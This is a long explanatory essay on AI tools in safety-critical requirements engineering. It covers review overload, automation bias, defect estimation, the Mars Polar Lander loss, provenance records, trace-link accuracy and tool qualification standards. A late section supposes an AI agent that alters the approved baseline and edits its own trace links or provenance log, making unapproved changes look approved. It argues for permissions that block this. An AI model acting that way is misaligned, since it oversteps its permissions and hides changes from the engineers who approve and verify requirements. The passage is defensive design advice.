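In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. It measures output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before merging. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, monthly output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

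The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The table shows approximate counts, calculated from the published percentages, for every 100 pull requests before the change.

| | Before | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a person without comment | 50 | 146 |
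| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more in total, but the number of changes that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled. After controlling for each change's author, month and size, He and colleagues found that AI-labeled changes were no less likely than others to get a human review. Reviewers seem to have had less attention to give to every change, rather than neglecting AI-written work in particular.

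Automated reviewers filled much of the gap, as the share of pull requests with an AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. But an AI review is a poor replacement for a human one if the two find different things. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT-4 suggested about 2.4 times as many changes as human reviewers in 240 pull requests, but identified only 10 percent of the problems the humans reported. Newer models may do better.

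The company's quality figures didn't get visibly worse. For example, developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that such figures miss many defects. The figures would be even less reassuring for a medical device, because a wrong requirement could take years to cause an accident.

The study's main estimate is that AI raised each developer's output by 46 percent. The data come from one company with generous AI budgets, where developers chose when to start using the tools.

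Open-source projects show similar signs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the AI projects of 224 organizations, where people reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, so a few heavy users probably account for it. In the projects studied in *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors who owned little of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

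### Reviewing before seeing the tool's findings

The simplest remedy for the second form of automation bias is to hide the AI checker's findings until the reviewer has submitted their own. The tool can then add to the reviewer's findings without directing the reviewer's attention.

Tufano and colleagues suggested this order but didn't test it. Their results allow a rough estimate of the benefit. A developer working alone missed about half of the planted problems, and ChatGPT missed 58 percent. If these misses were independent, both would miss 0.5 × 0.58 = 29 percent, so together they would find 71 percent, compared with about 50 percent for the developer alone. The real gain would probably be smaller, because some problems are hard for everyone. This order doesn't save the reviewer any time, but seeing ChatGPT's review first didn't save developers time either.

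Hiding the findings doesn't help when the error is in the AI draft, since the reviewer has to read the draft. For critical values, the reviewer could write down an expected range before opening the draft. A reviewer who has asked the pharmacist how long the drug may stop, and has written down "10 minutes", is unlikely to accept 5 seconds without questioning it.

### Limits on volume

John Fitch's crash barrier session with ChatGPT produced 125 requirements in six hours. If a careful review takes 15 minutes per requirement (an assumed figure), reviewing them takes about 31 hours. A project can calculate this in advance:

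requirements per week = reviewers × review hours per week × 60 ÷ minutes per requirement

Two reviewers with six hours each could handle 48 requirements a week, so the tool shouldn't deliver more than that. The limit is meant to keep reviewers from silently approving drafts when they pile up. The evidence for it is indirect, because the study by He and colleagues shows what happened at a company where output exceeded what reviewers could handle, but doesn't compare it with a company that limited the volume.

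Giving reviewers more time won't help much unless they use it well. In Broccia and colleagues' experiment, students who took longer scored lower, probably because weaker students needed more time. Khojah and colleagues' participants spent longer on the labeled code but didn't inspect it more thoroughly. It makes more sense to limit how much each reviewer has to check and to tell reviewers exactly what to do with the time, such as opening the source of every number.

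### A second reviewer, and how many defects are left

A second reviewer helps only if the two reviewers miss different defects, as with repeated runs of an AI checker. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues the same about doctors who use a language model for a second opinion, and proposes that hospitals check whether the doctor and the model make mistakes on the same cases. For the pump, a nurse and a pressure specialist would probably be a better pair than two specialists from the same team.

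Two independent reviews also make it possible to estimate how many defects neither reviewer found. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count fish in a lake. Suppose Anna finds 20 defects, Ben finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. Ben has found 10 of Anna's 20, or half. If he is equally good at finding all the others, his 15 are half of the total, so the total is 30. In general,

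estimated total = Anna's defects × Ben's defects ÷ defects in common

Here that is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. Together they found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25, so about five remain.

This works only if Ben hasn't seen Anna's list. If he has, he will confirm many defects that he wouldn't have found alone, and may look less carefully elsewhere. Suppose there really are 30 defects. Ben now confirms 18 of Anna's 20 but finds only two of the other ten:

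| | Ben works independently | Ben sees Anna's list first |
|---|---|---|
| Anna finds | 20 | 20 |
| Ben reports | 15 | 20 |
| In common | 10 | 18 |
| Estimated total | 30 | 22 |
| Found together | 25 | 22 |
| Apparently left | 5 | 0 |
| Really left | 5 | 8 |

The review has become worse, but the estimate makes it look complete. If Ben confirmed everything on Anna's list, the formula would always give zero remaining defects. The same would happen if "Anna" were an AI checker whose findings Ben read first. The developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment behaved much like Ben.

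The estimate can be wrong even when the reviewers are independent. Some defects, such as missing requirements, are hard for everyone to find, so the reviewers' findings overlap more on the easy ones and the estimated total is too low. When reviewers look for different things, the estimate is too high. For every 100 problems that human reviewers reported in the 240 pull requests, ChatGPT-4 suggested about 240 changes but identified only 10 of the 100. The formula would give 100 × 240 ÷ 10 = 2,400 problems, which is implausibly high. Many of the suggestions may also not have been real problems, so a team has to remove false alarms before applying the formula.

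The estimate is also unreliable when the numbers are small. If Anna and Ben had found eight defects in common instead of ten, it would rise from 30 to 37.5. A team shouldn't use it to declare a specification finished, but a large estimate is a good reason for another review.

### Planted defects

A team can also measure its reviewers' detection rate directly by planting known errors in a copy of the specification. If the reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the rate is 60 percent. If they find 18 real defects in the same review, the estimated total number of real defects is 18 ÷ 0.6 = 30. This estimate is very rough because, with only 20 planted errors, the 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate is about 36 to 81 percent, which gives a total between 22 and 50.

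Planted errors could plausibly also keep reviewers alert, because errors would no longer be rare, but the studies here provide little evidence for this. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a classroom trial in which researchers planted small, realistic bugs in AI-written code and gave students feedback to teach them to review such code. The trial covered 2,636 sessions, but the participants were students learning to program, not engineers approving a specification.

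Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the same AI checker scored 0.939 on errors the researchers constructed and 0.827 on errors physicians selected. If people show the same pattern, planted errors will make reviewers look better than they are. The team should plant errors only in a copy and keep a list of them, because a forgotten one could end up in the pump.

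### Written reasons for acceptance

An engineer can click "approve" without thinking, so a project can require a written reason for each accepted value. Researchers call measures like this cognitive forcing because they are meant to make people think before they decide. According to *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, one trial of cognitive forcing with medical students did not reduce diagnostic errors. This casts some doubt on the approach, though the trial didn't test written reasons for accepting a requirement.

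A reviewer can satisfy a weak version of the rule by typing "looks reasonable" 48 times, or by having an AI tool write the reasons. The rule is more likely to help if it requires something the reviewer can get only by opening the source, such as the page with the pharmacist's limit. Even if this doesn't make reviewers more attentive, the approving engineer can see which values nobody has traced.

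### Do reviewers lose the skill they need?

Bainbridge's irony also applies to engineers. In February 2026, PPI SyEN ran a column on how the next generation will gain enough depth to guide AI tools if engineers mostly review work instead of creating it. An engineer who has worked out how slowly pressure builds up at 1 mL per hour will probably question a 5-second alarm, while one who has only approved such numbers may not.

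There is some evidence that beginners learn less with AI. In Broccia and colleagues' experiment, students who started without ChatGPT improved by about 12 percent in the second session, while those who started with it improved by about 7 percent. But the design can't settle the question. Two groups with two sessions each give only four average scores, which are used to estimate five quantities: the starting level, the difference between the groups, the gain from practice, the effect of ChatGPT and the difference in learning. Both the learning result and the 8 percent drop in detection therefore depend partly on the assumptions in the statistical model. Everyone also had the Snake requirements second, and those may have been easier.

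Students who started with ChatGPT still improved, so using a tool early doesn't prevent learning altogether. Broccia and colleagues also cite studies in which language models helped newcomers navigate documentation, although the newcomers still needed human mentors.

These studies offer little evidence about experienced people beyond personal impressions. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees, a graduate student, felt that their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI now generated everything. A two-week experiment can't show whether an engineer with 20 years of practice will lose the ability to judge a requirement. Research cited by He and colleagues suggests that the ability to check AI output is concentrated among experienced developers, which makes it risky for a company to stop training new ones.

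Broccia and colleagues recommend that students learn to inspect requirements by hand before they get AI help. A company could do the same with junior engineers, and have them continue to write some requirements and do the calculations behind them themselves. This uses up some of the time the tools save, but the company will eventually need those engineers to approve safety requirements.

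## What should the traceability record contain?

Reviewers will miss some errors, so somebody will eventually have to find out where a wrong requirement came from and what else depends on it. This takes two records. Trace links connect a requirement to what it depends on and what depends on it. The provenance record shows how the requirement's wording came about, including who or what wrote it, from which material, and why a person accepted it.

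For the pump's 10-minute alarm limit, the trace links might be these:

| Linked item | What the link shows |
|---|---|
| The nurse has to learn of a blockage in time | The need behind the requirement |
| The pharmacist's 15 minutes and the nurses' 5 minutes | The source of the number |
| A blockage stops the drug and nobody notices | The hazard it controls |
| The alarm threshold of 20 kPa | The design choice that has to meet it |
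| Block the tube at 1 mL per hour and time the alarm | The test that verifies it |

The provenance record shows that an AI tool first proposed the 5-second value, which the traceability links don't show. Engineers need the links to find the test, and they have to update them whenever the design changes. The provenance record describes something that has already happened, so nobody should edit it afterwards. A later change to the requirement gets its own entry.

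### The sentence that Mars Polar Lander lost

NASA permanently lost contact with its Mars Polar Lander when it reached Mars on December 3, 1999. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, appointed a board to investigate. The board concluded in JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss* (2000) that the lander probably crashed because its software shut down the engines too early. The system requirements included a sentence that might have prevented this, but the software requirements did not.

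Each of the lander's three legs had a sensor that signaled contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander could tip over, so a signal from one leg was enough to stop them. But the legs unfolded at an altitude of about 1,500 meters, and the movement could make a sensor briefly signal a touchdown.

The first system requirement for the sensors had three sentences. In short, they said:

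1. Read the sensors 100 times per second.
2. Start before the lander enters the atmosphere, to keep the processor's workload constant.
3. Don't use the readings until the lander is 12 meters above the surface (later changed to 40 meters).

The software specification included everything in the touchdown requirements except the third sentence. The software therefore stored a touchdown whenever a sensor gave two positive readings in a row, even at 1,500 meters, and never cleared it. At 40 meters, it checked whether the sensors were faulty. By then the false signal had passed, so the sensors appeared to be working, and the software could act on the touchdown it had stored earlier. The lander would have fallen the rest of the way and hit the ground at about 22 meters per second (50 mph).

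With a reading every 10 milliseconds, a false signal of at least 20 milliseconds would always produce two positive readings. In tests, the signals typically lasted 5 to 33 milliseconds. The lander sent no data during its descent, so the board couldn't prove this explanation, but JPL reports that it had little doubt.

A simple table of trace links might not have revealed the gap. The software specification covered the requirement's first two sentences, so a table with one row per requirement could have shown the whole requirement as covered. Following INCOSE's rule that a requirement should be singular would have helped, because the third sentence would have had its own row with no links.

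The third sentence also didn't give its reason. It was meant to protect against failed sensors and false signals, but it mentioned neither. A leg test on June 16, 1997, indicated the false signals, but the software team didn't consider them when it reviewed the touchdown code two weeks later. The engineer responsible for the sensors wasn't at the review. JPL suggests that even a systems engineer who knew about the signals might have thought the 40-meter rule had solved the problem.

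Testing didn't expose the error because the testers worked from the software specification. In a 1998 test of the whole lander, the sensors were wired incorrectly, and the team didn't repeat the leg deployment after fixing the wiring. Shortly before the landing, a team of more than 50 experts listed this failure as a possibility. JPL recounts that the contractor's description of the software and its testing reassured them. If they had asked to see the test for the 40-meter rule, they would have found that there wasn't one.

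People made this mistake without AI, but an AI tool that rewrites or merges requirements can lose a sentence in the same way. ChatGPT did this when it dropped the main requirement for John Fitch's crash barrier.

### What belongs in a provenance record

The lander's software also had an unrelated fault, which involved wrong values in a database. In response, JPL recommended that the database describe in detail how engineers had derived every value. A provenance record applies the same idea to the wording of requirements. Each field should answer a question that an accident investigator might ask:

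| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Which other requirements did this version draft? |
| Settings | Could the tool search for documents on its own? How random was its output? |
| Prompt | Did someone ask for a number that nobody had? |
| Source documents, with versions | Did the tool have the current hazard analysis or an old one? |
| Raw output | Did the error come from the tool? |
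| Human edits | Did a person introduce the error, or remove a correct condition? |
| Checks run | Who compared each value with its source, and what did they find? |
| Reasons for acceptance | What did the approving engineer believe about the drug, the patients and the tube? |
| Approver | Who can explain the decision? |
| Date | What did the team know at the time? |

The prompt field should contain more than what the engineer typed. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a model's response depends on the prompt, the retrieved context, the prompt template and the model's configuration. The template is the fixed text that the software adds to the user's request, and engineers may never see it. The retrieved context consists of passages the tool looked up. If the tool found "5 seconds" in another pump's specification, only a record of the retrieved passages would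 explain the number.

Some tools already keep part of this record. *ReqGenX* (2026) describes a tool that breaks old specifications into small statements and generates new requirements documents from them. The tool stores each result with an identifier, the original statement, and the document and section it came from. This lets a reviewer compare the output with its source, though the developers don't claim that it is complete traceability for industry.

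*From Prompting to Engineering* (2026) reports what practitioners suggested recording about prompts, including the goal, the model and version, the prompt, the system instructions, the context and the constraints. Most of these describe the request, but a safety project also needs a record of what the tool produced and what people did with it. The paper argues against using one template for every task, which is reasonable because a suggested trace link needs fewer fields than a drafted requirement.

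Under "checks run", the record should state what the reviewer checked, against which specification, and who the reviewer was. An entry such as "Reviewed, OK" isn't useful because it omits these details. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) points out that a rule requiring people to review all AI work doesn't by itself record them either.

An AI tool can also write parts of the record. In the trial described in *Agile V* (2026), which covered only eight requirements, an AI agent produced six kinds of audit document as a by-product of the work, including one explaining the reasons for decisions. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes developers who worked under a nuclear quality standard and linked logs of their AI sessions to the corresponding development tasks. They found that AI-written summaries of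 the logs shortened or obscured what the agent had decided. Extra instructions could reduce the problem, but it's safer to keep the log itself. If an AI tool writes the reason for acceptance, the record no longer shows what the engineer was thinking.

### Why rerunning the prompt is no substitute

The record should contain the model's output as well as the prompt, because running the same prompt again can produce a different answer. Suppose the model outputs 60 seconds in seven runs out of ten and 30 seconds in the other three. An investigator who reruns the prompt and gets 60 still can't tell which number the engineer saw.

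Turning down a model's randomness doesn't make its results repeatable. When Shefa and colleagues set GPT-5.4 to its least random setting, identical runs still found from 20 to 50 percent of the defects. By the time of an investigation, the provider may also have withdrawn the model, or somebody may have changed the template or the documents the tool searches.

*DUCTILE* (2026), a paper on AI agents in engineering analysis, allows for this randomness. It requires a log of the model, prompt, tool versions and inputs, so that a run is either reproducible or "cause-attributable", meaning that someone can work out what caused the result. It also calls for timestamps and checksums. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file does. With the stored output, the cause is often easy to find. If "5 seconds" is in the output but not in the prompt or any of the sources,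 the model introduced it.

A team can rerun a prompt to estimate how often it produces unsupported content. If the same model and prompt produce an unsupported number in 30 of 50 runs, the team should recheck everything else it drafted with that prompt.

### The record for the pump alarm

The provenance record for the pump's main alarm requirement could look like this. The details are invented, but the reasoning is the same as in the checks described earlier.

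> While the pump is infusing at 1 to 300 mL per hour, if the tube becomes blocked, then the pump shall sound the blockage alarm within 10 minutes of the start of the blockage.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and version | ExampleLM 4.2, build 0814 |
| Settings | Temperature 0.2; search limited to approved project documents |
| Prompt | "Draft a requirement for the blockage alarm from the attached need, hazard and notes." Full text and template stored with a checksum |
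| Source documents | Given to the tool: stakeholder needs, version 2; hazard analysis, version 3; hospital notes, version 1. Added by the engineer: pharmacist's letter, version 1; nurse interviews, version 1 |
| Raw output | "The pump shall promptly alert the user within 5 seconds of an occlusion and stop the infusion." |
| Human edits | Anna deleted "promptly" and "5 seconds", moved the stop to a separate requirement, and added the flow range, the 10 minutes and the start of the timing |
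| Checks run | Anna and Ben traced every value independently and found no source for 5 seconds. The pressure calculation gives an alarm after 6 minutes at 1 mL per hour. The consistency check found a conflict with the 90-second rule, which the team deleted |
| Reasons for acceptance | The most critical drug may stop for 15 minutes, and a nurse needs up to 5 minutes to respond. The pharmacist's answer covers adult wards only |
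| Approver | Carla, approving engineer |
| Date | Drafted September 14, 2026; approved September 28, 2026 |

Suppose a premature baby is harmed in 2028 after 9 minutes without the drug, although the pump worked as specified. The record shows that the AI tool's number did not contribute to the harm, because Anna had replaced it, and that the 15-minute limit never covered premature babies. The investigators can then ask why a hospital was using the pump on a ward for newborns, and which other requirements rely on the same letter.

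Carla didn't write or check the requirement. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* describes developers who treat the person directing the AI as the author, however much of the work the AI produced. The nuclear standard they follow requires someone other than the originator to verify the work, so the record has to identify the originator, who for this requirement was Anna.

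### How accurate are AI-proposed trace links?

Companies often have thousands of requirements with missing or outdated links. An AI tool can check existing links or propose new ones. Precision is the share of proposed links that are real, and recall is the share of real links that the tool proposes.

In *TVR*, Niu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested link checking on 2,132 pairs of requirements from a car manufacturer's system. The requirements concern fault codes, which a car stores when, for example, one of its control units stops receiving messages from another. The researchers' partner company spends several weeks a year checking such links by hand. Of the links in this set, 204 were false. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

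| Checker | False links caught, of 204 | Real links wrongly rejected, of 1,928 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2, plain prompt | 5 | 2 | 90.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, plain prompt | 91 | 323 | 79.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 16 fixed examples | 179 | 29 | 97.5% |
| TVR | 190 | 10 | 98.9% |

Claude 2 had the highest accuracy of the 13 models tested with a plain prompt, but it was useless for this job. A program that accepted every link would have scored 90.4 percent.

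TVR is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a search step. For each pair, it finds six similar pairs, including both real and false links, that people have already judged, and adds them to the prompt. This works very well when the examples use the same kind of wording as the pair being checked. When Niu and colleagues allowed only examples with a different kind of wording, the share of false links that TVR detected fell from 93 to 75 percent. A team that relies on such a tool should therefore be careful when a new supplier writes requirements in its own style.

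The researchers also compared TVR with SentenceBERT, an older program that measures how similar two sentences are in meaning. SentenceBERT made 292 mistakes and TVR made 24, but they were never wrong about the same pair. So if engineers had checked only the 316 pairs on which the programs gave different answers, about 15 percent of the total, they could have corrected every mistake. That result is probably too optimistic, because the researchers chose SentenceBERT's cutoff to suit this dataset. But comparing two different programs is more promising than running the same model again. Taking the majority of ten runs barely improved the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with fixed examples.

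Proposing missing links is harder to evaluate. People confirmed 85.5 percent of the links that TVR proposed, so about one in seven was wrong, but Niu and colleagues don't report recall for this task. The evidence for more recent models has the same gap. In the Rust study by Dąbrowski and colleagues, 53 to 91 percent of the top five suggestions were right, depending on the model, prompt and type of link, but recall couldn't be calculated because nobody had a complete list of the real links.

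*TraceLLM* (Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine, 2026) cites an earlier study by Rodriguez and colleagues in which an early Claude model reached a recall of 0.85 on an aerospace dataset but a precision of only 0.38, so more than six in ten of its proposed links were false. These figures may be too high, because the study used a small part of the dataset and tested the prompts on the same data used to design them. Alturayeif and colleagues kept separate data for the final test and tried eight models on four datasets. Their prompts beat earlier methods, but they still recommend that human analysts review the proposed links.

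The accuracy of automatic links also depends on how people write the requirements. In *How Requirements Quality Makes (or Breaks) Traceability Link Recovery*, Hey and Frattini (2026) looked for 28 kinds of defect in 189 descriptions of what users do with a system, then used five tools to link the descriptions to program code. The tools performed worse when sentences didn't start with a noun phrase. They performed better when the descriptions included implementation details, presumably because the code contains the same terms. Good requirements leave such details out, and a team shouldn't add them just to improve the links. But it should expect automatic links to code to be less accurate for well-written requirements.

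### False links and missing links

Researchers often assume that a missing link is the worse error. *Synergistic Enhancement of Requirement-to-Code Traceability* (2025) makes this argument and therefore uses the F2 score, which gives more weight to recall. The general formula, with P for precision and R for recall, is

F = (1 + b²)PR ÷ (b²P + R)

With b = 2, the result is F2. With b = 0.5, precision counts for more. The early Claude model's precision of 0.38 and recall of 0.85 give 0.68 with b = 2 and 0.43 with b = 0.5. So whether the tool looks decent or poor depends on which error matters more. (Alturayeif and colleagues list its F2 as 0.43, which seems to be the other score.)

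Whether recall or precision matters more depends on what the links are for. Recall matters more when an engineer wants to know what a change might affect, because a false link takes a minute to dismiss, while a missing link could leave a dangerous requirement unexamined.

But a false link is worse than a missing one when a team uses links to claim coverage, for example that every safety requirement has a test. A missing link leaves a blank in the coverage report that someone will look into, while a false link hides the gap. For instance, a tool might link the pump's limit on the surge of drug to the blocked-tube test because both mention a blockage. That test only times the alarm and doesn't measure how much drug comes out when the tube clears, so nobody would have tested the limit.

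Suppose a pump has 100 safety requirements, and 10 of them have no test. A tool finds the right test for 81 of the other 90 and proposes a false link for three of the untested ones:

| | Coverage report shows a test | Coverage report shows a blank |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement has a test (90) | 81 | 9 |
| Requirement has no test (10) | 3 | 7 |

An engineer who investigates the 16 blanks will find nine existing tests and seven real gaps. The other three gaps stay hidden, even though the tool has 96 percent precision and 90 percent recall.

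A coverage report should count only links that a person has confirmed by opening the items at both ends. Recording links during the work also helps. *ReqToCode* (2026) notes that all methods for recovering links, including those that use language models, work after the fact. An engineer writing a test already knows which requirement it's for and can record the link in a few seconds.

### Finding what a change affects

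Suppose the hospital's purchasing department switches to a cheaper, softer tube. The new tube stretches to hold an extra 1 mL of the drug for every 100 kPa of pressure, twice as much as the old one. None of the pump's requirements mentions this property, so a search of the specification for "tube stretch" would find nothing.

With good trace links, an engineer can start from the measurement of the old tube and follow the links to the 20 kPa threshold that relies on it, then to the two requirements the threshold has to meet:

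| | Limit | Old tube, 20 kPa | New tube, 20 kPa | New tube, 10 kPa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to alarm at 1 mL per hour | 10 minutes | 6 minutes | 12 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Drug released when the tube clears | 0.15 mL | 0.14 mL | 0.24 mL | 0.14 mL |

The new tube breaks both requirements. Halving the threshold fixes them, but 10 kPa is about the pressure change from moving the pump up or down by one meter, so false alarms may increase. The team has to repeat the tests and ask the nurses again before it approves the change.

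An AI tool can suggest affected items that have no recorded link. It should suggest too many rather than too few, because the engineer will check each one anyway.

Links can also become false without anyone touching them. Niu and colleagues describe how links remain in place after somebody changes, merges or deletes a requirement. When a requirement changes, the software should mark all its links as doubtful until someone has checked them. *Agile V* adds a table showing which requirements are new, modified or unchanged in each development cycle, so an auditor can quickly see what the team should have rechecked.

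### What to recheck when the model changes

A new model version changes the tool, so the team's experience with the old version may no longer apply. *DUCTILE* calls for a new evaluation after any change to the model, prompts, tools or design practice. Engineers don't need to redraft the specification, because the new version doesn't change any requirement they have already approved.

The practical way to test a new model version is to run it on a fixed set of requirements and links with known errors before using it for real work. A newer version can be worse, as with OpenAI's models in the NASA test. The team should also retest its standard prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. If the team has replaced the checker, drafts still awaiting approval need new AI checks.

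The record should also include the version of any embedding model used for search. Many tools find relevant passages by using such a model to convert text into lists of numbers and then comparing the lists. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, converting the text again with a different embedding model silently invalidates all earlier comparisons.

Providers sometimes update a hosted model without changing its name. Where possible, the team should select a fixed version. Otherwise, it can run the test set regularly, say weekly, to detect changes in the tool's behavior.

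The provenance record also lets the team find every requirement that a given version drafted. If the team discovers that an old version tended to drop conditions about hospital wards, it can recheck only the requirements which that version drafted. Without the version field, it would have to recheck every requirement.

### Why an AI agent shouldn't alter the baseline

An AI agent is a program in which a language model takes actions itself, such as searching a database or editing a file. An agent connected to the requirements database could find conflicts and prepare corrections overnight. It should be able to read the baseline and propose changes, but not make them.

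The baseline is useful because everyone can assume that a named person approved what's in it. If an agent changed the alarm limit from 10 to 12 minutes, the designers and testers would work from the new number, and the pump would pass its test. The trace links would still look complete, and nobody would have a reason to compare the requirement with the pharmacist's letter again.

The database should block the agent from editing the baseline, because a model may not follow an instruction in the prompt. The agent's account needs permission to read the baseline and write to a separate area for proposals, and only the approving engineer's account should be able to move a proposal into the baseline. The agent also shouldn't be able to confirm its own trace links or edit the provenance log, because it could then make an unapproved change look approved.

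Each proposal should show the old and new wording side by side, with the reason and the affected links. The engineer can then approve or reject it, as in the prototype by Abbasi and colleagues.

Approving every corrected comma individually can waste engineers' time. A team can reduce this by grouping changes that don't affect the meaning into a single approval, but a person should decide which changes qualify, because moving a comma can change which part of a sentence a time limit applies to. The team's weekly limit on reviews should also cover the agent's proposals.

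### How much to keep

Storage space is a weak reason not to keep full records. If drafting each requirement produces 200 kilobytes of text, roughly 100 pages, 50,000 requirements produce 10 gigabytes, which fits on a phone.

People's time is much more expensive. If an engineer spent five minutes filling in each record by hand, 50,000 records would take about 4,200 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. But software can record the model, settings, prompt, sources, output, edits and date automatically. People only have to enter the checks and reasons and give their approval, so a lighter record can save time there. A name and one line may be enough for a requirement that could at worst cause inconvenience, but a requirement that could kill someone needs the full entry. The automatic fields are still worth keeping for every requirement, because a team may later discover that one was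 more dangerous than it seemed, as with the pump's 90-second rule.

The developers in *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* suggest keeping full logs of recent work and simplified or compressed versions of older ones. This may suit software that changes every week. But a pump can stay in use for ten years or more, and by the time of an accident, its requirements logs will be among the oldest. For safety requirements, the team should compress the files without removing anything.

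Confidentiality is a better reason to limit the record. The hospital notes may contain patients' names, and the prompts may describe an unreleased product. A full log puts all this in one place, and a court could order the company to hand it over. Engineers should remove patients' details before they give the notes to the tool, which also keeps the details from the model's provider. Instead of a copy of each source document, the log can contain its name, version and checksum, while the document stays in a system with restricted access. The company then has to keep that version for as long as the pump is in use, because a checksum can confirm that a document is the right one but can't be used to recover a deleted one.

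## What do safety standards ask of the AI tool?

The provenance record identifies the tool that proposed a requirement's wording, but the team must also justify relying on that tool. This problem is older than language models, since a faulty compiler can introduce a bug into correct code. Safety standards address it through tool qualification, the evidence a team needs before it may rely on a development tool's output.

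The details differ between industries, but the principle is much the same. A tool needs evidence of its own if its errors could reach the product and no later step would reliably catch them. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) gives the compiler as an example. Aerospace projects typically don't qualify their compilers, because tests of the finished software verify what the compiler produced. (The forum is a user group of the two bodies that publish the aviation software standards, and its papers aren't official policy.)

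This reasoning works less well for requirements. Testers work from the requirement, so the tests that expose a compiler's mistake won't expose an alarm limit that an AI tool made up. Pothon (2015), in *Dissimilar tools*, points out that many errors in code generators are harmless because the generator crashes or the compiler rejects its output. No similar check rejects a requirement with an invented value such as "within 5 seconds". Whether an AI drafting tool needs qualification therefore depends mostly on what people do with its output.

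Tool qualification finds errors. Krauss, Rejzek and Hilbes (2015), in *Tool qualification considerations for tools supporting STPA*, cite a 1999 survey of aviation software developers. Of the participants who had qualified their tools, 44 percent found errors in development tools and 57 percent in verification tools.

### Aviation: three criteria and five levels

DO-178C is the main standard for software in aircraft, and its companion DO-330 covers the qualification of tools. A team works through four steps:

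1. Does the team use the tool to meet one of the standard's objectives? If not, the tool needs no qualification.
2. Does someone verify the output independently of the tool? If so, it needs none either.
3. Otherwise, which of three criteria describes the tool?
4. Which qualification level follows from that criterion and from how critical the software is?

Criterion 1 covers tools that could insert an error because their output becomes part of the software. The Forum for Aeronautical Software lists requirements among these outputs. A criterion 3 tool can at worst fail to detect an error. Criterion 2 also covers tools that could miss an error, but whose results the team uses to justify reducing other verification or development work.

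EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), from the European aviation regulator, shows how the criteria correspond to the tool qualification levels (TQLs):

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | Hazardous | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
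| C | Major | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | Minor | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

(Krauss and colleagues print a version with stricter levels for some tools in criteria 2 and 3. The table here follows the regulator.)

TQL-1 is the most demanding level, with 76 objectives, while TQL-5 has 14. At TQL-5, the team treats the tool as a black box and needs no evidence about how its developer built it. The Forum for Aeronautical Software estimates that most tools belong at this level.

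An AI tool that drafts requirements for level A software would need to meet 76 objectives if nobody verifies the requirements, and none if engineers independently verify every one.

The exemption in step 2 is harder to get for a checking tool. The independent verification has to include "confirmation of the activity" that the tool replaces. Reviewing the defects an AI checker flags isn't enough, because that can't reveal the ones it missed. To avoid qualifying the tool, an engineer would have to repeat the search for defects across the whole specification.

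### Cars: impact and error detection

ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, uses two questions to set a tool confidence level (TCL). Krauss and colleagues describe the scheme from part 8 of the 2011 edition.

The team first decides the tool's impact. It chooses TI1 if it can argue that the tool can't introduce an error into a safety-related item or fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. The team then rates its confidence that it will prevent or detect the tool's errors, with TD1 for high confidence, TD2 for medium and TD3 for anything less.

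| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

The name "tool confidence level" (TCL) is confusing, because a high level means the team needs more evidence before it can trust the tool. A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. For tools at TCL2 and TCL3, the standard offers four qualification methods: a good record of past use, an evaluation of how the developer built the tool, validation by testing, or development of the tool according to a safety standard. For the most critical vehicle functions, it highly recommends one of the last two.

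*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes the same process and notes that engineers determine a tool's impact separately for each use. Because one AI chatbot can draft, check and link requirements, a team can't classify it once for all three uses.

### IEC 61508: a text editor or a code generator?

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, and several industries have standards based on it. Its software part covers any software "used to develop a safety-related system", according to the scope published by the Estonian standards body EVS (2010), so it isn't limited to software inside the product. It sorts development tools into three classes:

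| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Produces nothing that can directly or indirectly contribute to the executable code | Text editor |
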